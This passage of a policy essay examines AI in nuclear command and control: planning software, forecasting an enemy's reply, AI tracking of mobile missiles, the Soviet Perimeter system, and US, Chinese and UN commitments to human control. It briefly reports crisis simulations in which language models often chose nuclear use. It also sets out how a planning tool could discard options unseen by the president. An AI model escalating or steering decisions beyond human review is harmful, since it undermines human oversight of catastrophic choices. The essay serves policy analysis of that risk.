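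Combining data could weaken the check that worked in 1979 and 1980. If operators see only one merged assessment, a fault in the merging software will reach all of them. Designers can avoid this by keeping a separate line to each sensor station and training crews to use it. Erin Dumbacher goes further in a *Foreign Affairs* essay. According to a Bulgarian digest by Dnes.bg, Dumbacher wants people to keep control of early warning as well as launch, because a false alarm or a convincing fake video could mislead a leader who still controls the launch decision.

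### The case for planning aids

People who want better planning software for nuclear forces usually point first to the weaknesses of plans made without it. A president who dislikes every prepared option may have to choose one anyway or wait while the staff prepares another.

In a crisis that lasts days, software could give the president more time to think by speeding up the staff's planning. If the president may need a particular strike option by 6 a.m. on Friday and the staff takes 48 hours to prepare it, the president has to ask for it by 6 a.m. on Wednesday. If software cuts the work to six hours, the request can wait until midnight on Thursday, and the enemy may have withdrawn by then.

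Supporters also want options much smaller than an all-out strike. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, quoted in CSIS's *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control*, argued that flexible options, including low-yield ones, would "raise the nuclear threshold". The reasoning is that an enemy may use one small weapon if it thinks the United States can answer only with hundreds of large ones and so would not answer at all. Keay and Peters (2025) argue in *Learning to Love the Bomb* that planning for limited nuclear war makes deterrence more credible and prepares for a war that could happen. They see AI and wargaming as possible aids, but concede that any conclusions are provisional because nobody has fought such a war.

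The third complaint is that plans are rigid. When the Joint Chiefs briefed President Kennedy on the war plan in 1961, they warned him that too many options would cause confusion and make success less certain. That worry was reasonable when staffs did most of the work by hand, but software that quickly recalculates flight paths and arrival times weakens it. Jackson's study of retargeting and the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment both grew out of a wish to change a plan after a war had begun.

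These arguments are strongest for work done before a crisis or early in one, when specialists can still check the results, and weaker once an attack is on its way. If a president has only ten minutes, a new option is of little use unless someone has time to check it and send it to the crews.

### Forecasting the enemy's reply

Peters, of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, thinks the Pentagon should use AI models as one input when it predicts how an enemy might respond to a strike. He accepts that handing launch decisions to a computer would probably do more harm than good, and he cites the crisis simulations in which language models often used nuclear weapons.

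His example is an American attack with conventional weapons on a Chinese naval base on Hainan island. The model would combine profiles of Chinese leaders with their assumed aims, their forces and how much they have at stake. It might then give these chances:

| Chinese response | Chance in Peters's example |
|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| Nothing | 20% |
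| A nuclear strike on the US base in Guam | 10% |
| A nuclear strike on Hawaii | 2% |

The total chance of a nuclear reply is 12 percent. A president willing to accept a risk of up to 15 percent might approve the attack at that figure, but would cancel it if told 20 percent. Researchers would need about 60 comparable attacks to measure a true rate of 12 percent to within eight points, and none has occurred. The precise percentages would therefore come mostly from assumptions about Chinese leaders, much as the outcomes of RAND's games came from the rules its analysts wrote for their imaginary Soviet leaderships.

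Peters's best reply would be that people have no better data. An adviser who tells the president that China "probably won't go nuclear" is also guessing, and may not say how she reached her view. Peters concludes that if AI can predict an enemy's reactions better than people can, it is irresponsible not to use it. The argument is sound, but it depends on AI making better predictions than people, which nobody has shown it can do.

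Researchers could partly test such software on conventional crises, which happen often enough to measure its accuracy. *The New Republic* describes Rhombus Power, a company that makes such forecasts and has a $200 million contract with the US Air Force. According to *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, its software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 percent, were accurate. That figure means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. If most concerned whether a quiet base would stay quiet, a program that always predicted "no change" might do as well.

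Rhombus officials also say that during a flare-up between India and Pakistan, their product identified activity at Pakistani bases that could have looked like preparation for nuclear war but was not. If so, the software had a calming effect. The claim comes from the company, but it describes a more promising use than Peters's table, because an analyst can look for more evidence of whether trucks at a base are carrying warheads or food but cannot look up the probability that China would attack Guam.

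Software's advice to a leader would be hardest to check when it mattered most. Even if a forecast listed only 30 assumptions, a president with six minutes would have 12 seconds for each and no time left to discuss the decision. Advisers could check assumptions beforehand, but some important ones, such as what the enemy's leader believes at that moment, will be new. Automation bias makes it risky to assume that the president and advisers would set aside a forecast they couldn't check.

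### Speed and small strikes

A tool that prepares small strikes may make leaders more willing to order them. Someone who would never order a full-scale attack might approve two low-yield weapons against a remote airfield, especially if the software estimates few deaths and a high damage expectancy. Planners who favour such options believe that having them will deter the enemy. Critics fear that the president will see them as a way to win a limited war. Both effects could occur at once, and there is no record of limited nuclear wars from which to judge which is stronger.

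Faster planning software could let a president wait longer before asking for a strike option, but it could also let a president order the strike before a diplomat has reached the other capital. One panellist at the Federation's roundtable argued that delay itself can calm a crisis, because diplomacy and other human work slow events down. The Federation notes that this view conflicts with the Pentagon's "AI-First" strategy, which treats adopting AI as a race. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) warns that present systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information.

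Whether faster software leads to faster decisions therefore depends partly on procedure. A government could use the time saved to get a second opinion, or require a minimum delay before any strike that is not a response to an attack already under way. In promising to "accelerate decision-making", Cotton did not specify which part of the process should go faster.

### Finding the other side's missiles

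Some of the most serious risks to nuclear stability come from software that has no part in launching weapons. A country deters attack by being able to strike back even after losing many of its weapons, so it hides some in submarines or on trucks that move around. If a rival can use AI to find them in satellite images, radio signals and sonar data, the country may fear a first strike that leaves it unable to strike back.

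Take a country with 20 mobile missiles, and a rival that can track and destroy each one independently with the same probability.

| Chance of destroying each missile | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | About 1 in a million |
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |

At 50 percent, a first strike would be madness. At 95 percent, an attacker would succeed completely about one time in three, and a reckless leader might be tempted. The defender has to guess the true figure. If it fears 95 percent when the real figure is 50, it may put its missiles on higher alert or decide to fire early. The Federation describes this as pressure to use the weapons or lose them.

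Retired Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, similarly wrote in an article quoted by *The New Republic* that it would be "especially destabilizing" if countries used AI widely to detect and continuously track each other's nuclear forces on land, at sea and in the air. The magazine connects such tracking with "left of launch" operations, an American term for using sabotage, cyberattacks or bombing to stop missiles before they take off. Supporters call these operations defensive, but a government whose missiles are the targets has little reason to agree, because the same tracking data would help an enemy strike first.

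Tracking could also reassure the country that does it, though not its rival. If satellites show that the rival's missile trucks have stayed in their garages, the country's leaders have less reason to fear a surprise attack.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union automated part of its launch system because it feared a disarming strike. The system, called Perimeter and often known as the Dead Hand, went into service in about 1985. It was meant to ensure that the country could strike back even if an American attack had killed its leaders.

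The fullest accounts come from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear communications, and from David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on him. Hoffman reports that Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic system and rejected it. In the version they built, the process had five steps:

1. The high command switched the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation and tremors.
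3. The system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked.
4. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, the power to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers gave the order, special rockets would fly over the country and radio launch commands to the surviving missiles.

Some former Soviet officials contradicted this account after the Cold War, telling American interviewers about a trigger that needed nobody in the bunker, and popular descriptions often repeat their version. The accounts may differ partly because people confuse the design that Soviet leaders rejected with the one they built. Yarynich's account deserves more weight because it is more detailed and he knew the system well, but no outsider has been able to inspect the system. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. Its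 present design is secret, so outsiders do not know whether the officers are still part of it.

Even on Yarynich's account, which left the launch decision to officers, software determined whether the leaders were probably dead and, if so, transferred their authority to people who would never normally have had it. The officers could refuse to launch, but they would be underground, cut off from Moscow and relying largely on the signals that had activated the system, so they would have little means of checking its conclusion. Perimeter used fixed rules and, as far as anyone has reported, did not learn from data.

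Perimeter may have made a launch in response to a false warning less likely. A leader who knows that retaliation is certain can wait after a doubtful warning to see whether any missiles land. Without such a system, the leader may feel obliged to fire at once. Yarynich defended Perimeter on these grounds. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a similar system to deter attacks on Washington.

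Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that an automated system could also serve an aggressor. They gave members of the British parliament and the public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. Participants found the threat more convincing when an automated system was to carry it out, and were more likely to back down. They explain that such threats are usually hard to believe because carrying them out would be suicidal, and that a machine that cannot reverse the decision removes that doubt. A survey can't show how ministers would act in a real war, but this one gives a reason why a government might want to automate a launch, or pretend that it had.

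### What governments have promised

The main American commitment is one sentence in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. In it, the United States promised to keep a person involved, or "in the loop", in every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to at least some warning and advice. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* quotes the sentence in full and interviews two former officials. One of them, Chris McGuire, recalled that colleagues at the Pentagon had found the idea odd and that it got into the review almost because they had more pressing concerns. Britain and France adopted versions of the commitment later that year.

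The 2022 sentence is a statement of policy, which a new administration can change. Creedon, Edelman and colleagues report in *Trump's nuclear review* (2026) that the Pentagon was reviewing nuclear strategy in the spring of 2026, but on too small a scale to count as a formal posture review. No published document appears to have withdrawn or renewed the 2022 sentence.

Congress added its own provision in Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which President Biden signed on 23 December 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*. In the first of the section's two parts, which AGORA reproduces in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, Congress takes the view that AI offers opportunities to strengthen early-warning networks and strategic communications, and to reduce the risk of collateral damage by making planning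 more efficient. It also calls for care that AI does not put critical strategic assets at greater risk.

The second part makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The safeguards it lists are the functioning of weapon systems, the checking of messages from command authorities, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" about using nuclear weapons.

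In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, says the provision ensures that final authorisation stays under human control. The text is weaker than that, because it uses "should", creates no penalty and requires no reports. It also protects human action in carrying out a president's decision but does not address how software may influence that decision. The Federation of American Scientists' overview of the following year's act, *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, mentions no AI provision.

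On 16 November 2024, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima. According to the American account, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's account included the same point. Pranay Vaddi, the other former official in the ChinaTalk interview, was pleased to get one sentence into both accounts, but would not call it an agreement. The statement has no definitions and no means of checking compliance. Scharre and Depp consider it a valuable first step.

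### The votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until countries have eliminated nuclear weapons. The wording appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

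The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear weapon state either opposed the text or abstained. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind governments, so these states are free to ignore this one.

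A government could vote against the resolution without wanting machines to launch missiles. The United States, Britain and France had already made their own commitments to human control. The resolution covers whole systems, while the Biden–Xi statement covers one decision. The resolution also opens by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. A government that relies on nuclear deterrence could object to the broader scope or to that opening claim.

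American policy on military AI in general did change, however. In 2024 the United States neither opposed nor abstained on a resolution on the subject, which passed in committee by 165 votes to 2 (United Nations, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*). A year later it voted against the successor, which the Assembly adopted by 167 to 5. The second resolution led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, which Klare (2026) describes in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* as the first such gathering under UN auspices.

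Little else changed in 2026. The review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In October, India told a UN committee that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The General Assembly appears not to have held a second vote on AI in nuclear command by that month.

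### Do the rules cover planning aids?

The table compares the four texts with the four roles. Some entries are open to interpretation, because none of the texts divides the subject into these roles.

| Text | Warning | Preparing options | Advising a leader | Ordering a launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | Human in the loop where "critical to informing" the president | Unclear | Human in the loop where "critical to informing" the president | Human in the loop |
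| Section 1638, 2024 | Encouraged, with care | Encouraged, with care | Not mentioned | Human action required to carry out the president's decision |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Human control of the decision |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Human control and oversight | Only if planning software counts as part of NC3 | Probably human control and oversight | Human control and oversight |

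All four keep a person in the launch decision, which almost no one proposes to give to software. The rules mostly don't cover planning aids, and the only text that mentions them supports their use. McGuire would approve. He calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong, since he expects AI throughout the system and wants to protect only the decision to use the weapons.

His position works if the decision can be separated from the preparation, but planning software can shape a decision long before anyone makes it. A planning tool might examine 40 possible strikes and discard 35 that score badly. One of the 35 might be a conventional attack that the tool underrated because its data on an air-defence site were out of date. The staff would check the other five carefully, and the president would choose one after a full discussion with human advisers. That would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement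 and Section 1638, and probably the 2022 review, even though the president never learned that there was a non-nuclear option.

A rule for planning aids could require staff to record what the software discarded and why, and require someone outside the planning team to review a sample of these records before a crisis. It could also bar any tool from briefings to the president unless testers had examined it for that use. Neither requirement would slow a launch decision, because the work would be done beforehand. Outsiders would find it very hard to verify that a country was following such a rule, since nuclear plans are among a government's most closely guarded secrets.
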